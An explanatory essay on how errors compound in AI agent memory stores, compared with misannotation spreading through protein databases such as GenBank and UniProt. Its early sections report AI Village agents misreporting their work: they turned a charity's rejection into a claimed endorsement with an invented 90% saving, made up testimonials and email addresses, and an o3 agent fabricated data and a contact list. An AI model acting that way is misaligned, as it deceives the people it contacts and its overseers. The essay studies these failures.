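# How errors compound when AI agents write and read the same knowledge stores

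## Stores that machines both write and read, and the argument from protein databases

AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks over many steps. Many of them now keep written records in a store, which is any body of text or records that agents read in later tasks, such as a wiki, a folder of notes or a searchable collection of documents. A single item in a store, such as a page, a note or a database record, is an entry. When the same machines write and read a store, they can base new entries on a mistaken one. Biologists have had this problem since the 1990s in their protein databases, where software copies descriptions from old records to new ones, and they have measured how often the descriptions are wrong. Whether agent stores go wrong in the same way depends on how closely they resemble protein databases.

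### A rejection that became an endorsement

A small case from late 2025 shows most features of this problem. It took place in the AI Village, a long-running project in which agents built on several companies' models pursue open-ended goals, each with its own computer, memory file and access to a shared group chat. The goal at the time was to reduce global poverty. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 built a web tool that checks which benefits a person may claim, and the Claude agents emailed charities to promote it. Only Heifer International replied, and it turned the tool down twice, once in reply to Opus 4.1 and once in reply to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

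Tekofsky recounts in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that Sonnet 4.5 then told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but had also "validated" it, which amounted to "social proof". Opus 4.1 added that claim to its memory file, which already contained its own accurate note of the rejection. Over tens of emails, Opus 4.1 came to claim that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it globally. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that the charity had fully adopted it. Kozobarich adds in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that the supposed validation was saved to memory as something to include in all future outreach, and that by the end the agents claimed the tool had cut Heifer's manual screening time by 90%.

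The false note explains where the claim came from, but it explains less well how far the claim grew, because the same agents invented users and testimonials for a puzzle game without any misleading note to prompt them. In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky also warns that events in the Village are existence proofs, not controlled measurements, and reports that the newer agents of 2025 were more truthful than the older ones. The case therefore shows that a wrong entry can spread from one agent to another and into outgoing work, but experiments are needed to measure how often this happens.

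### How an agent reads and writes

A language model takes in text and produces text. It can work directly only with the text in its context window, which is limited in size. Using the model does not change it, so anything it works out is later lost unless something saves it. An agent is a language model inside a program that gives it text, carries out the action it chooses (such as running a command, clicking a button or sending an email) and returns the result.

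With a store attached, the agent goes round a loop of four steps: retrieve, act, observe, write. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, puts the loop into two formulas, given here in slightly simplified notation:

$$a_t = \pi(x_t,\; R(M_t, x_t),\; g_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

At step *t*, the agent receives an input *x*, such as a user's request. The function *R* retrieves entries from the memory *M* that seem relevant to the input. The model *π* chooses an action *a* based on the input, those entries and its goals *g*. The environment returns an observation *o* and sometimes a score *r*. The function *U* then updates the memory. Du stresses that *U* should not only append entries but also summarise, merge duplicates, resolve contradictions and delete.

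In the second formula, a new entry can rest on the observation *o* and the old memory *M*. The observation brings in direct evidence, meaning support from outside the store, such as an experiment, an original document or the observed result of an action. The old memory brings in whatever earlier entries contained, right or wrong, both directly, when *U* summarises it, and indirectly, because it influenced the choice of action. An entry that rests on other entries and not on direct evidence is a derived entry. The loop doesn't require the agent to mark which kind of entry it is writing, which is why Du remarks that one bad write can pollute the store for many steps afterwards.

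Kozobarich explains that each session in the Village opens with a prompt containing the agent's goal, the recent chat and its memory file. The agent takes one action at a time, and after 40 actions it decides what to add to the file. When the file grows too long, the agent summarizes it and continues from the summary. This process tends to preserve conclusions but lose the doubts about them. An agent built on OpenAI's o3 had a habit of making up placeholder data when it could not find the real data, and Tekofsky guesses that the note "this is made up" dropped out as the memory shrank. o3 once came to believe in a contact list of 93 people that had never existed. The belief spread to every other agent, and they lost more than eight hours to it.

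### Three kinds of agent store

Agent memory is text that an agent saves in one session and retrieves in later ones. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a version in which every session starts fresh and the memory is a directory of text documents that the agent reads and writes with ordinary file tools. Several agents can also share a memory. GitHub's Copilot programming assistant keeps one shared memory for each code repository, so that what the agent writing code has learned can help the agent reviewing it (GitHub, 2026).

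A wiki is a set of linked pages that an agent maintains on some subject. *Karpathy's LLM Wiki as Agent Memory* (Jones, 2026) describes one that Jones uses to track conference speakers, sessions and trends, based on a design by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The original materials stay unchanged in one folder, and the agent follows a file of instructions to write the pages in another. In later sessions the agent starts from its own summary pages and opens the originals only when it needs to.

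In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection of documents, called a retrieval corpus, and gives the best matches to a language model before the model answers. At first, the corpus held documents written by people, such as encyclopedia articles. In agent systems, Du notes, it fills with records of the agents' own work: logs of tool use, observations, users' corrections, and partial plans.

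### How proteins get their descriptions

A protein is a chain of amino acids. Living things use about twenty kinds of amino acid, so biologists can write a protein as a string of letters, called its sequence. The chain folds up, and the job it does in the cell is its function. For example, one protein carries oxygen, and another, an enzyme, speeds up a particular chemical reaction. A protein's database record describes its function in an annotation.

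Protein sequences are easy to produce, because machines read DNA in bulk and software translates the genes. Establishing a protein's function takes experiments on the protein, and nobody has done those for most proteins. Goudey, Geard and colleagues (2022), in *Propagation, detection and correction of errors using the sequence database network*, compared 10.6 million bacterial protein records that name a class of enzyme with all the records they could find in which an experiment supported the class. They found 11,400 records with experimental support, about one for every 930 that name a class.

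The rest get their descriptions mostly by annotation transfer. A laboratory sequences a bacterium, and software locates its genes and searches the databases for known proteins with similar sequences. When it finds a good match, it copies the annotation to the new protein's record. This is reasonable because proteins with a common ancestor often keep similar sequences and functions. But the new record then enters the database, and software can copy from it in later searches. Goudey and colleagues call this a feedback loop.

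Copying an annotation from one protein record to another assumes that the existing annotation is correct and that the software has chosen a suitable record to copy from. If the first assumption fails, an old error spreads. If the second fails, a correct annotation is copied to a protein too distantly related to share the function, which creates a new error. This second kind of error could be common, because 19% of the 10.6 million enzyme records shared less than 35% of their sequence with the nearest tested enzyme of the class they named. Those annotations may still be correct, but there is little reason to be confident in them.

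### GenBank, Swiss-Prot and TrEMBL

GenBank is the US National Institutes of Health's annotated collection of all publicly available DNA sequences. The National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI) runs it and exchanges data daily with sister archives in Europe and Japan. According to NCBI's *GenBank Overview*, most new data come directly from the researchers who produced them. These researchers also supply the annotations, and GenBank creates a protein record for each protein they mark. Each record belongs to its submitter, and NCBI states that third parties cannot alter it. A biologist who spots a wrong annotation in someone else's record can ask the submitter to correct it, but the submitter may not do so.

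UniProt, run by a consortium of European and American institutes, has a central database in two parts. Swiss-Prot, the reviewed part, dates from 1986. Its curators read the scientific literature and write or check each entry. Bateman, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *UniProt*, describe these entries as summaries of experimentally verified or computationally predicted information, with an expert's evaluation, so a reviewed entry has not necessarily been tested by experiment. TrEMBL, the unreviewed part, takes in protein sequences from GenBank and its partner archives, and software annotates them. One of its systems, UniRule, sorts proteins into families and passes experimentally verified annotations on to the unstudied members. By 2024 another, Google's language model ProtNLM, had named more than 28 million proteins previously labelled "uncharacterized".

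TrEMBL is far larger than Swiss-Prot. According to *Multi-Modal CLIP-Informed Protein Editing*, Swiss-Prot had 570,420 entries in January 2024 and TrEMBL had 251,131,639, or about 440 unreviewed entries for every reviewed one. UniProt has since cut TrEMBL sharply, mainly to remove near-duplicates. In *UniProt data pruning and the growing invisibility of the dark proteome*, Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder (2026) found about 141 million entries marked to stay across both parts, including all of Swiss-Prot. Curators have reviewed well under one percent of them.

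### The argument, and what would defeat it

The worry about agent stores takes the protein databases as its model. Set out in steps, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Most new entries are derived from existing ones.
2. Readers cannot tell derived entries from those with direct evidence.
3. Ordinary use does not expose the errors.
4. Correcting an entry leaves its copies wrong.

Therefore the wrong share of the store rises as the store grows.

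That conclusion does not follow from copying alone, because faithful copying reproduces right entries as readily as wrong ones and leaves the share of errors unchanged. For the share to rise, copying must introduce new errors, as annotation transfer does when it is applied too broadly, and existing errors must rarely be removed. Premises 2, 3 and 4 supply the second condition.

Premise 1 fails for any store whose entries mostly record fresh observations, such as an agent's notes on which commands made a program's tests pass, or a wiki whose pages an agent writes from original documents and never from other pages. The argument also loses most of its force if software copies only from tested proteins, as UniRule is meant to. Nearly every entry is then derived, but each is a single step from an experiment, so a bad copy is never copied again.

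A label that states what an entry is based on would defeat premise 2. UniProt marks the source of each piece of information, so that, as *Exploring protein glycosylation across GlyGen, UniProtKB, and related knowledgebases for data integration* explains, a user can trace it to a publication, a transfer rule or an algorithm. In GenBank, Goudey and colleagues found structured information about the origin of annotations in 73% of 123 million bacterial records. Some agent stores have begun to record origins as well. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* mentions a log of which agent and session a memory came from, and GitHub stores facts about a repository with citations to the code that supports them. The log is weaker than the citations because it identifies the writer but not what the writer based the entry on. Labels also help only if readers act on them. Opus 4.1 had both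 Heifer's rejection and Heifer's "validation" in the same short file, and used the wrong one.

Whether ordinary use exposes an error probably depends on what the entry is about. A biologist can cite a protein's annotation for years without running the experiment that would refute it, but a wrong shell command fails the first time an agent tries it. Premise 3 is false of a store to the extent that using an entry tests it against something outside the store, or that the system checks entries before use, as GitHub's does when it compares a stored fact's citations with the current code. The claims about Heifer faced no such test. The agents had made up most of the email addresses, so few people could object.

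A typing error illustrates Premise 4 most clearly. Goudey and colleagues describe an earlier study that traced the misspelling "Putaitve", for "Putative", through 99 protein records, where it had evidently spread by automatic copying. Many of the earliest records had since been corrected, but in 2022 the misspelling was still present in 83 records in GenBank and 46 in RefSeq, NCBI's curated counterpart to GenBank. Updates usually reach a record that was generated whole from another in the same family of databases, but not one that only borrowed an annotation, because often nobody recorded where the annotation came from. NCBI's *NLM GenBank and SRA Data Processing* also cautions that other websites and databases hold snapshots, which may miss later changes and may still show records that NCBI has removed.

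To make premise 4 false, a store would need to record links from each entry to everything derived from it, and to follow those links whenever the entry changes. Expiry is a cruder alternative. GitHub deletes Copilot's memories after 28 days, so an uncorrected copy cannot last much longer than that unless an agent has used it to write a new memory in the meantime.

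## How much misannotation has been measured in GenBank and UniProt

A wrong annotation looks just like a right one, so researchers can't measure a protein database's error rate by reading its records. They need an independent way to establish what a sample of the proteins do. They have compared different annotators' work, checked records against well-understood enzyme families, deliberately added errors to see what changed, and tested proteins in the laboratory. Their estimates of the error rate range from almost zero to nearly 90%. It is harder to determine how many errors were copied from earlier ones, because errors can also arise separately.

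### Thirty-seven well-studied enzyme families

The most detailed check against known families is *Annotation Error in Public Databases* (Schnoes, Brown and colleagues, 2009), which used enzymes because the reaction an enzyme speeds up can be defined exactly. Biologists group enzymes into superfamilies, whose members descend from a common ancestor and share some chemistry but may carry out quite different reactions. Each superfamily contains families, whose members carry out the same reaction in the same way. Schnoes and colleagues picked 37 families from six superfamilies. For each family, experiments had already identified the amino acids that do the chemical work.

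In February 2006 they downloaded four databases: Swiss-Prot, TrEMBL, GenBank's non-redundant protein collection (NR) and KEGG, a database of metabolic pathways. They ran a keyword search, read every annotation it found, and kept 7,255 sequences whose records named one of the 37 functions. Each sequence then had to pass four tests:

1. It matches the pattern of the superfamily.
2. It matches the pattern of the family that its record names.
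3. It has the amino acids that the reaction needs.
4. It matches the family pattern at least as well as the least typical genuine member does.

The patterns were hidden Markov models, which are statistical profiles of the known members' sequences, used to score new sequences. A sequence that failed any test counted as misannotated, meaning its record listed a function it does not have, or a more specific one than the evidence supports.

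In the three databases that rely mainly on software, the misannotated share averaged between 5% and 63%, depending on the superfamily. Families within one superfamily differed even more. In the enolase superfamily, NR had no wrong records for fuconate dehydratase, but 90% of its records for mandelate racemase were wrong. Ten of the 37 families had more than 80% of their records misannotated in at least one database. Swiss-Prot, where human curators check the entries, had error rates close to 0% for most families but high rates for a few. It did no better than the other databases only for the terpene cyclases, the best-annotated superfamily, where 4% of its records were wrong, compared with 3% to 8% elsewhere.

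The results of the four tests are themselves computer predictions, so Schnoes and colleagues checked them against experiments. They searched the literature on 1,155 sequences that had failed and found evidence contradicting the result for six. Biologists had meanwhile characterised 27 of the proteins in the laboratory, and the tests had classified 26 of them correctly. Loosening the cut-offs in the fourth test changed few results.

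They treated "putative mandelate racemase" as the same claim as "mandelate racemase", because words such as "putative" and "probable" have no defined strength. This decision raises their misannotation rates, which will look too high to anyone who thinks a hedged guess should not count as an error.

### Overprediction

In NR, 85% of the errors were overpredictions, meaning the annotation was more specific than the evidence allowed. Typically the protein belonged to the right superfamily, but the record also named a particular family without good reason. For example, one protein was annotated as galactonate dehydratase but scored 126.6 against that family's profile, while the lowest-scoring genuine member scored 843.6. Later evidence pointed to a related enzyme, gluconate dehydratase.

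The other 15% were cruder errors. Some proteins lacked an amino acid that the reaction needs, and some were unrelated to the superfamily. A soybean protein was labeled glyoxalase I in both NR and Swiss-Prot, although an experiment had shown it to be a glutathione transferase.

Overprediction can also happen when a qualifying word is dropped. Pfam, a database of protein domains (the distinct parts that make up many proteins), has domains named "mandelate racemase/muconate lactonizing enzyme", which occur in enzymes with many different functions. Annotators copied the name without the word "domain". The resulting annotation appears to describe an enzyme that carries out both reactions, but no such enzyme exists in that superfamily. Schnoes and colleagues excluded these records from their error rates. The AI Village agent that lost the note "this is made up" from its memory seems to have made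 much the same mistake.

An overprediction can occur without an earlier error, because software can infer more from a correct annotation than the evidence supports. The 85% figure therefore shows that annotation transfer often creates errors, which is one premise of the argument about growing stores. It doesn't measure how often software then copied those errors to other entries.

### The rise between 1993 and 2005

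Schnoes and colleagues also sorted the NR sequences by year of deposit. Almost none of the sequences deposited in 1993 were misannotated, compared with about 40% of those deposited in 2005. These figures cover only each year's new sequences, so the misannotated share of the whole collection was below 40% in 2005.

Owners rarely corrected misannotated records. When the team later rechecked a random 111 of the 1,112 NR records that had failed, 107 (96%) still had the same annotation, three had a corrected one, and one no longer named a function. The team had judged all the records as they stood in 2006, so owners of older records had had more time to correct them, but this probably did little to make older records look more accurate.

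The rise is therefore probably real, but copied errors are not the only possible cause. By 2005, genome projects were depositing large numbers of proteins that nobody had studied. Annotation software would have made more overpredictions on these proteins even if every record it copied from had been correct.

### Which errors are copies

Schnoes and colleagues say they cannot settle this, because NR records do not show how each annotation was made, but they offer two pieces of indirect evidence. The first is a protein labelled a mandelate racemase in NR that passed all the tests for a fuconate dehydratase. Eleven other NR records had the same wrong name and sequences so similar that fewer than 10<sup>−150</sup> matches that good would be expected by chance. The second is an animated map of the NR sequences from 1993 to 2005, with lines joining similar ones. Over that period, single proteins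 with a wrong annotation often gain similar neighbours with the same wrong annotation.

Copying would produce both patterns, but software can also make the same mistake independently on similar proteins. Suppose a program compares twelve nearly identical sequences with the same genuine mandelate racemase. It may overpredict the function of all twelve without reading any of its earlier results. This is re-derivation, in which the error arises afresh each time from a shared source or a shared weakness in the method. Correcting the first wrong record early enough would have stopped a chain of copies, but it would not have prevented any of the re-derived errors.

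Copying is easier to prove when an annotation contains an error that sequence analysis could not produce, such as the misspelling "putaitve". Promponas, Iliopoulos and Ouzounis (2015), in *Annotation inconsistencies beyond sequence similarity-based function prediction*, found that 62 of the 99 records with this misspelling fell into eight families of similar proteins, as one would expect if software had copied descriptions between related proteins. However, six of the eight families came from a single genome project, so much of the spread may have happened within one team's annotation process.

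Promponas and colleagues give a better example, which begins with a May 2010 record for a fungal protein that supposedly consisted of a nuclear pore protein fused to an enzyme called aconitase. The fusion was almost certainly an artefact of piecing together the fungus's DNA. Between November 2012 and April 2014, four nuclear pore proteins from other fungi were recorded as aconitases. These four proteins do not resemble aconitase at all, so the name cannot have come from their own sequences.

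One small test shows that an error in an existing database record can cause an error in a new annotation. *Probabilistic annotation of protein sequences based on functional classifications* (2005) describes an automatic classifier that gave a protein the wrong enzyme class with a stated probability of 1. The classifier had relied on a similar protein in Swiss-Prot, whose record disagreed with the publication it was based on. After the researchers corrected that record, the classifier put the first protein in the right class.

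The misnaming of proteins as IMP dehydrogenase, an enzyme that cells use to make one of the building blocks of DNA and RNA, spread from one database to another. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2003), in *Protein family classification and functional annotation*, found at least 18 proteins wrongly given this name or a related one. Most real IMP dehydrogenases have a part that carries out the reaction and two further parts called CBS domains, which also occur in unrelated proteins. The misnamed proteins whose structure the paper shows had CBS domains but lacked the part that carries out the reaction. Software had evidently found a strong match to a fragment of the enzyme and transferred the whole enzyme's name.

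That origin looks like re-derivation, since any genome project could make the same mistake, but the error then spread by copying. Wu and colleagues corrected all the records in their own database, but Swiss-Prot and TrEMBL had corrected only some, and the wrong names were still in RefSeq and in the protein translations of GenBank. The error also spread from protein records to KEGG's map of how the microbe *Archaeoglobus fulgidus* processes these building blocks, which included IMP dehydrogenase because of three misnamed proteins. When Wu and colleagues searched the microbe's whole genome, they found no such enzyme.

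These cases show that errors get copied, but they are too few to give a rate. Bell, Collison and Lord (2013), in *Can Inferred Provenance and Its Visualisation Be Used to Detect Erroneous Annotation*, counted repeated sentences, whether or not they were correct. In 2012 the free-text comments in TrEMBL contained about 26.7 million sentences, only 8,131 of them distinct. Much of that repetition is harmless, because a system such as UniRule attaches the same sentence to every member of a family. Sentences that remain in other entries after someone has removed them from the entry where they first appeared are more worrying. Bell and Lord (2017), in *On patterns and re-use in bioinformatics databases*, report 8,355 such sentences in UniProt. Not all of them are wrong, since an editor may remove a true sentence.

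### Adding errors in order to count them

Jones, Brown and Baumann (2007), in *Estimating the annotation error rate of curated GO database sequence annotations*, estimated the error rate without a set of known answers. They studied a database of the terms curators have assigned to proteins from the Gene Ontology (GO), a fixed vocabulary for describing what proteins do. Each annotation has an evidence code, a standard label for the kind of support behind it. The code ISS means that a curator inferred the function from a similar sequence.

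Their measure starts from pairs of similar proteins. For each pair, precision is the share of one protein's terms that also appear on the other's record:

$$P = \frac{n_m}{n_a}$$

Here *n<sub>a</sub>* is the number of terms on the record for the first protein, and *n<sub>m</sub>* is the number that match. Precision falls short of 1 partly because the two proteins really do differ and partly because some annotations are wrong. To separate the two causes, the team replaced correct and incorrect terms alike with false ones, at random, at rates from 2% to 40%. Precision fell along an almost perfectly straight line:

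$$P = B + mX$$

*X* is the rate of added errors, *B* the precision before any were added, and *m* the slope, which is negative. If adding errors moves precision down this line, removing the errors already present should move it up the same line. So the team estimated *M*, the precision that the annotations would have with no errors at all, and calculated how far back along the line it lay:

$$E = \left|\frac{M - B}{m}\right|$$

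For the similarity-based annotations, *B* was 0.305, *m* was −0.282 and *M* was 0.442. This gives an error rate of (0.442 − 0.305) / 0.282, or 49%. The error rate was 13% to 18% for annotations with other kinds of support, and 28% to 30% for all curated annotations together.

The calculated error rate depends on *M*, which nobody can observe, so Jones and colleagues estimated it in two ways. One assumes that any pair with at least one term in common would agree completely if there were no errors. The other uses pairs in which UniProt annotated both proteins and assumes those annotations have no errors. For the similarity-based group the two methods gave almost the same figure, which is encouraging, although neither assumption is true. The error rate is also sensitive to *M*, and would be 34% if *M* were 0.40.

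Even that lower figure is about twice the rate for the other annotations. The annotations it covers were inferences that human curators had made or accepted, so inferring function from similarity is risky whoever does it. It is still unknown whether the curators relied on wrong records or inferred too much from correct ones. Jones and colleagues wanted to trace each annotation back to the one it came from, but the database did not link them precisely enough.

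### A laboratory test of one enzyme class

In *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation*, Rembeza and Engqvist (2021) tested proteins from one class of enzymes in BRENDA, an enzyme database that imports its predicted annotations from UniProt. BRENDA sorts enzymes by EC number, a four-part code for the reaction an enzyme carries out. The class they chose, EC 1.1.3.15, uses oxygen to oxidise small acids such as lactate. In 2017 it had 1,058 distinct sequences, of which only 17 had experimental support.

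The researchers selected 122 sequences from across the class, ordered synthetic genes for them and had bacteria produce the proteins. Of these, 65 dissolved and could be tested. Every enzyme known to belong to the class contains a particular domain. Of the 24 tested proteins with that domain, 14 were active as expected. None of the 41 without it behaved like a typical member of the class. Six of these oxidised only one acid, and further experiments identified four other functions in the group.

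Proteins without the domain made up 78% of the class, and Rembeza and Engqvist conclude that at least that share was misannotated. They extrapolated this figure from 41 proteins, and some of the inactive ones may simply have folded badly in the bacteria. However, the missing domain and the other functions also support the estimate. By 2019 the class had grown to 1,659 sequences, but 11 fewer had the right domain, so the estimated misannotated share of the whole class had risen to 87%. An annotation program described in *Annotating the microbial dark matter with HiFi-NN* (2025) gave similar results, leaving 86% of the 2017 sequences and 90% of the 2019 sequences out of EC 1.1.3.15.

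According to Rembeza and Engqvist, the discoverers of one of the misclassified enzymes mistook it for an oxidase, and biologists at first mistook a relative of another for a glycolate oxidase. The pair suspect, but cannot prove, that these early mistakes led to the annotations of similar proteins. If so, restricting software to copying from tested proteins would not have prevented the errors, because the source proteins were considered tested.

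The researchers then examined all of BRENDA, using about 5.3 million representative sequences. About 18% shared less than a quarter of their sequence with the nearest tested enzyme of their class. This makes those annotations doubtful but doesn't prove them wrong, because unrelated enzymes sometimes carry out the same reaction and BRENDA doesn't record every experiment.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

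Newer annotation software includes machine-learning models that predict a protein's function directly from its sequence. de Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions*, checked the predictions of one such model, DeepECTransformer, for 453 poorly understood proteins of the bacterium *E. coli*. They compared each prediction by hand with the literature and several databases. They found existing evidence against 245 predictions (54%), while 166 (36.6%) were correct and 42 were uncertain. Nearly all the correct predictions either repeated what UniProt already had or were vaguer, and only three were new to UniProt.

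A human annotator would have avoided some of the errors. The model predicted that one protein makes mycothiol, which *E. coli* does not produce. In 126 cases it wrongly gave the same EC number to several proteins. It called twelve proteins histidine kinases although none resembled one, and experiments had already shown that eight of them do something else. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues suggest that the model falls back on labels that were frequent in its training data. Unlike the Swiss-Prot error behind the 2005 classifier, such an error cannot be traced to a single record and corrected there.

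Errors also spread at an earlier stage, when software decides where in the DNA a gene begins and ends. *Chimeric mis-annotations of genes remain pervasive in eukaryotic non-model organisms* (Bachler, Walsh and colleagues, 2025) examined 30 recently annotated animal and plant genomes and confirmed 605 cases in which RefSeq had fused two or more neighbouring genes into one. Annotators use existing gene descriptions as evidence for new genomes, and the search method favours fused genes because they are longer and so often get higher matching scores than the correct ones. In the swan goose, the 2017 annotation correctly had two separate genes, but copying led a later release to merge them.

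The latest measurement comes from the staff of BioCyc, a collection of databases that each describe one organism. In *Assessment of the impact of manual curation in BioCyc*, Caspi, Wilson-Mortier and colleagues (2026) compared the RefSeq annotations of ten bacterial genomes with the same annotations after curators had worked through the literature. The curators renamed 6,753 of the 26,126 proteins. Of the 1,907 name changes the team reviewed, roughly half altered the stated function and the rest only tidied up the wording. Extrapolated to all the changes, this means curators altered the stated function of about 13% of the proteins in an average genome, with a range from 5% to 23%.

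Caspi and colleagues consider 13% a minimum for misannotation, because curators can correct only proteins that someone has studied. However, their count includes records that were incomplete rather than false: some proteins went from "hypothetical protein" to a named function, and others from a general description to a specific one. The share of proteins with a wrong function could therefore be lower than 13% among the corrected records, and it is unknown among the rest.

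### Why the estimates differ so widely

Some of the spread in these estimates comes from how the studies measured error. The earliest studies compared the annotations that different groups had made of the same small genomes. *ENZYMAP* (2014) cites two of them, with error rates of 7% to 15% and 4% to 40%. A disagreement shows that at least one group is wrong, but the method misses any errors the groups share. Schnoes and colleagues therefore treat such figures as lower limits. The method is weakest where copying is common, because groups that have copied the same wrong record will agree.

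Measured error rates depend just as much on how a study defines an error. Schnoes and colleagues found hardly any errors in most of the Swiss-Prot families they checked, while Jones and colleagues cite a 2005 study that put Swiss-Prot's error rate at 33% to 43%. Both results can be right, because Schnoes and colleagues checked only whether a record named the correct reaction, while the 2005 study covered five types of annotation. Jones and colleagues counted missing terms as errors and accepted only exact matches, so a true but overly general term lowered their precision score.

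The choice of proteins also limits how far these rates generalize. Schnoes and colleagues chose superfamilies whose members look alike but do different things, which makes them harder to annotate than most, and they warn against applying their rates to whole databases. Their sample could not include records that said only "hypothetical protein". The machine-learning study used *E. coli* proteins that decades of research had not explained. EC 1.1.3.15 is one enzyme class among thousands. The BioCyc curators could correct only what other biologists had published.

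Comparisons within a study are more trustworthy than the error rates themselves, because the records on both sides were selected and judged in the same way. The more trustworthy findings are therefore that curated records are more accurate than automatic ones, that similarity-based annotations are less accurate than others, and that the share of wrong annotations rose over time in the enzymes studied. Measuring the error rate of a whole database would require a random sample of its records and an experiment on each sampled protein. None of these studies attempted that, and *Biological databases in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (2025) still describes the extent of error in current databases as poorly understood.

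## A model of copied errors: when the wrong share rises, levels off or falls

Measurements of protein databases give the share of wrong records at one moment, but they rarely show which errors software copied from earlier records. A mathematical model starts from assumptions about copying and calculates what share of a store should end up wrong. It also shows which assumptions change that share most.

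### Percolation in protein databases

In *Modeling the percolation of annotation errors in a database of protein sequences* (2002), Gilks, Audit and colleagues built a probabilistic model of what they call chains of misannotation, in which one wrong copy becomes the source of the next. In their model, annotations become less accurate as the database grows.

In a later paper, *Clustering the annotation space of proteins* (2005), Kunin and Ouzounis wrote that errors may spread exponentially as databases grow. Schnoes and colleagues later made the more guarded claim that copying can significantly degrade a database that already has enough errors.

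Real databases vary in quality from part to part, as the two parts of UniProt show. In *Percolation of annotation errors through hierarchically structured protein sequence databases*, Gilks, Audit and colleagues (2005) therefore applied their theory to databases arranged in levels and studied the quality of each level. A copy's accuracy depends on the level it came from, which may be much better or worse than the average.

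### A simpler model

The model that follows is an illustration and not one of theirs. A store grows one entry at a time. A share *f* of the new entries has direct evidence, and these entries are wrong at rate *d*, since experiments and observations can mislead. Every other new entry copies an existing entry picked at random. If that entry is wrong, so is the copy. If it is right, the copying introduces a new error with probability *e*, for example by making the claim too specific. When a share *p* of the store is wrong, the next entry is wrong with probability

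$$q = (1-f)\,[\,p + (1-p)\,e\,] + f d$$

As long as *q* is larger than *p*, new entries are worse than the existing ones and the wrong share rises. When *q* is smaller, the share falls. It settles where the two are equal:

$$p^* = \frac{(1-f)\,e + f d}{1 - (1-f)(1-e)}$$

Suppose that copying introduces an error 5% of the time and direct evidence misleads 1% of the time. If one new entry in ten has direct evidence, the wrong share settles at about 32%. If half of them do, it settles at about 6%. With no direct evidence, it rises toward 100%, because copying sometimes introduces errors but never corrects them.

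The 32% is more than six times the error rate per copy because most wrong entries inherit their error. Once the share has settled, a fraction 1 − *f* of the new wrong entries, here nine in ten, are copies of old wrong ones. Anyone tracing errors in such a store would mostly find copies, even though almost every error began as a slip in copying something correct.

The amount of direct evidence matters more than its quality. If direct evidence misled 5% of the time instead of 1%, the wrong share would level off at 34% instead of 32%. Doubling the share of new entries with direct evidence, from 10% to 20%, would lower that level from 32% to 17.5%.

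The wrong share can also fall without anyone correcting anything. If a store starts with 1,000 entries, 200 of them wrong, and half of all new entries have direct evidence, the wrong share halves to about 10% by the time the store holds 10,000 entries. But the number of wrong entries grows from 200 to about 1,000, so a falling error rate doesn't mean fewer errors.

### How slowly the share moves

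One new entry hardly changes a large store, so the share approaches its final level ever more slowly. If the store starts with *N<sub>0</sub>* entries and a wrong share *p<sub>0</sub>*, then at size *N* the wrong share is

$$p(N) = p^* + (p_0 - p^*)\left(\frac{N}{N_0}\right)^{-k}, \qquad k = 1-(1-f)(1-e)$$

Starting from 1% wrong, with the same error rates as before, this gives:

| New entries with direct evidence | After tenfold growth | After thousandfold growth | Final level |
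|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 30% | 100% |
| 10% | 10% | 20% | 32% |
| 50% | 4% | 6% | 6% |

A store has to grow a great deal before it nears the final levels in the first two rows. A store with no new evidence is still 70% right after growing a thousandfold. Swiss-Prot grew more than fiftyfold between the late 1980s and the early 2010s. An agent's memory that begins with ten notes has grown a thousandfold once it holds 10,000, so agent stores may get closer to their final levels than protein databases did.

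Schnoes and colleagues found that the share of new sequences that were misannotated rose from almost zero in 1993 to about 40% in 2005. The model cannot easily produce that rise with *e* at 5%, because even with no direct evidence and thousandfold growth, only about a third of new entries would be wrong. So *e* was probably well above 5% in the enzyme families they studied, which fits the finding that most of the errors were overpredictions. Copying may have multiplied the errors, but software must also have been making new ones at a high rate.

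### What the rates might be in practice

Few entries in protein databases have direct evidence. *Biological databases in the age of generative artificial intelligence* cites a 2017 count of 214,000 UniProt proteins with a unique enzyme number, of which about 7,000, or 3%, had experimental evidence for that number. More generally, the labels on biological sequences are mostly computer predictions, which may themselves rest on earlier predictions, according to Muralidharan, Fox and Pop (2024) in *The impact of transitive annotation on the training of taxonomic classifiers*. If 3% of new entries have direct evidence and *e* is 5%, the wrong share settles at about 60%.

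The error rate of copying is much harder to estimate. *Probabilistic annotation of protein sequences based on functional classifications* tested the simplest method, which gives each protein the enzyme class of its most similar relative. The researchers hid the class of each of 28,088 enzymes in turn and predicted it from the others. The method was wrong for 126 of them, or 0.45%. A more elaborate method that also estimated its own reliability assigned full confidence to its predictions for about 96% of the enzymes, and about 0.2% of those predictions were wrong.

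That test was easier than annotating a new genome. Most of the enzymes had obvious relatives in their own class, whereas a newly sequenced protein may have none. The test also took the existing labels as correct, so if two similar proteins had inherited the same wrong class, predicting one's class from the other's counted as a success.

Jones and colleagues estimated that 49% of similarity-based annotations were wrong, compared with 28% to 30% of all curated ones, which suggests a far higher rate of copying errors. If about 29% of the curators' sources were wrong, copying must have introduced errors into about 28% of the annotations taken from correct sources to bring the total to 49%. This figure is rough because the estimates behind it are rough.

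With 3% direct evidence, a copying error rate of 0.45% leads to a final wrong share of about 13%, and a rate of 28% leads to about 89%. The model is therefore not useful for predicting the error rate of a real database. It is more useful for comparing the effects of changes, such as more checking or a better choice of sources.

### Checking an entry before copying it

Suppose that readers, instead of copying whatever they find, notice half of the wrong entries they are about to copy and write the correct content into the new entry. With 10% direct evidence and *e* at 5%, the final wrong share falls from 32% to about 8%. If they notice only one wrong entry in ten, it still falls to 20%. Checking has such a large effect because it happens at every step of a chain, so an error keeps spreading only if readers miss it each time.

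If the reader can repair the old entry as well as the new one, the final share of wrong entries drops further, from 8% to about 4.5%, because the next reader who picks the old entry finds it correct. An agent that can edit a shared memory or wiki can make this repair, but someone who spots an error in another laboratory's GenBank record cannot. The agent can just as easily replace a correct entry with a wrong one, and the model does not include this.

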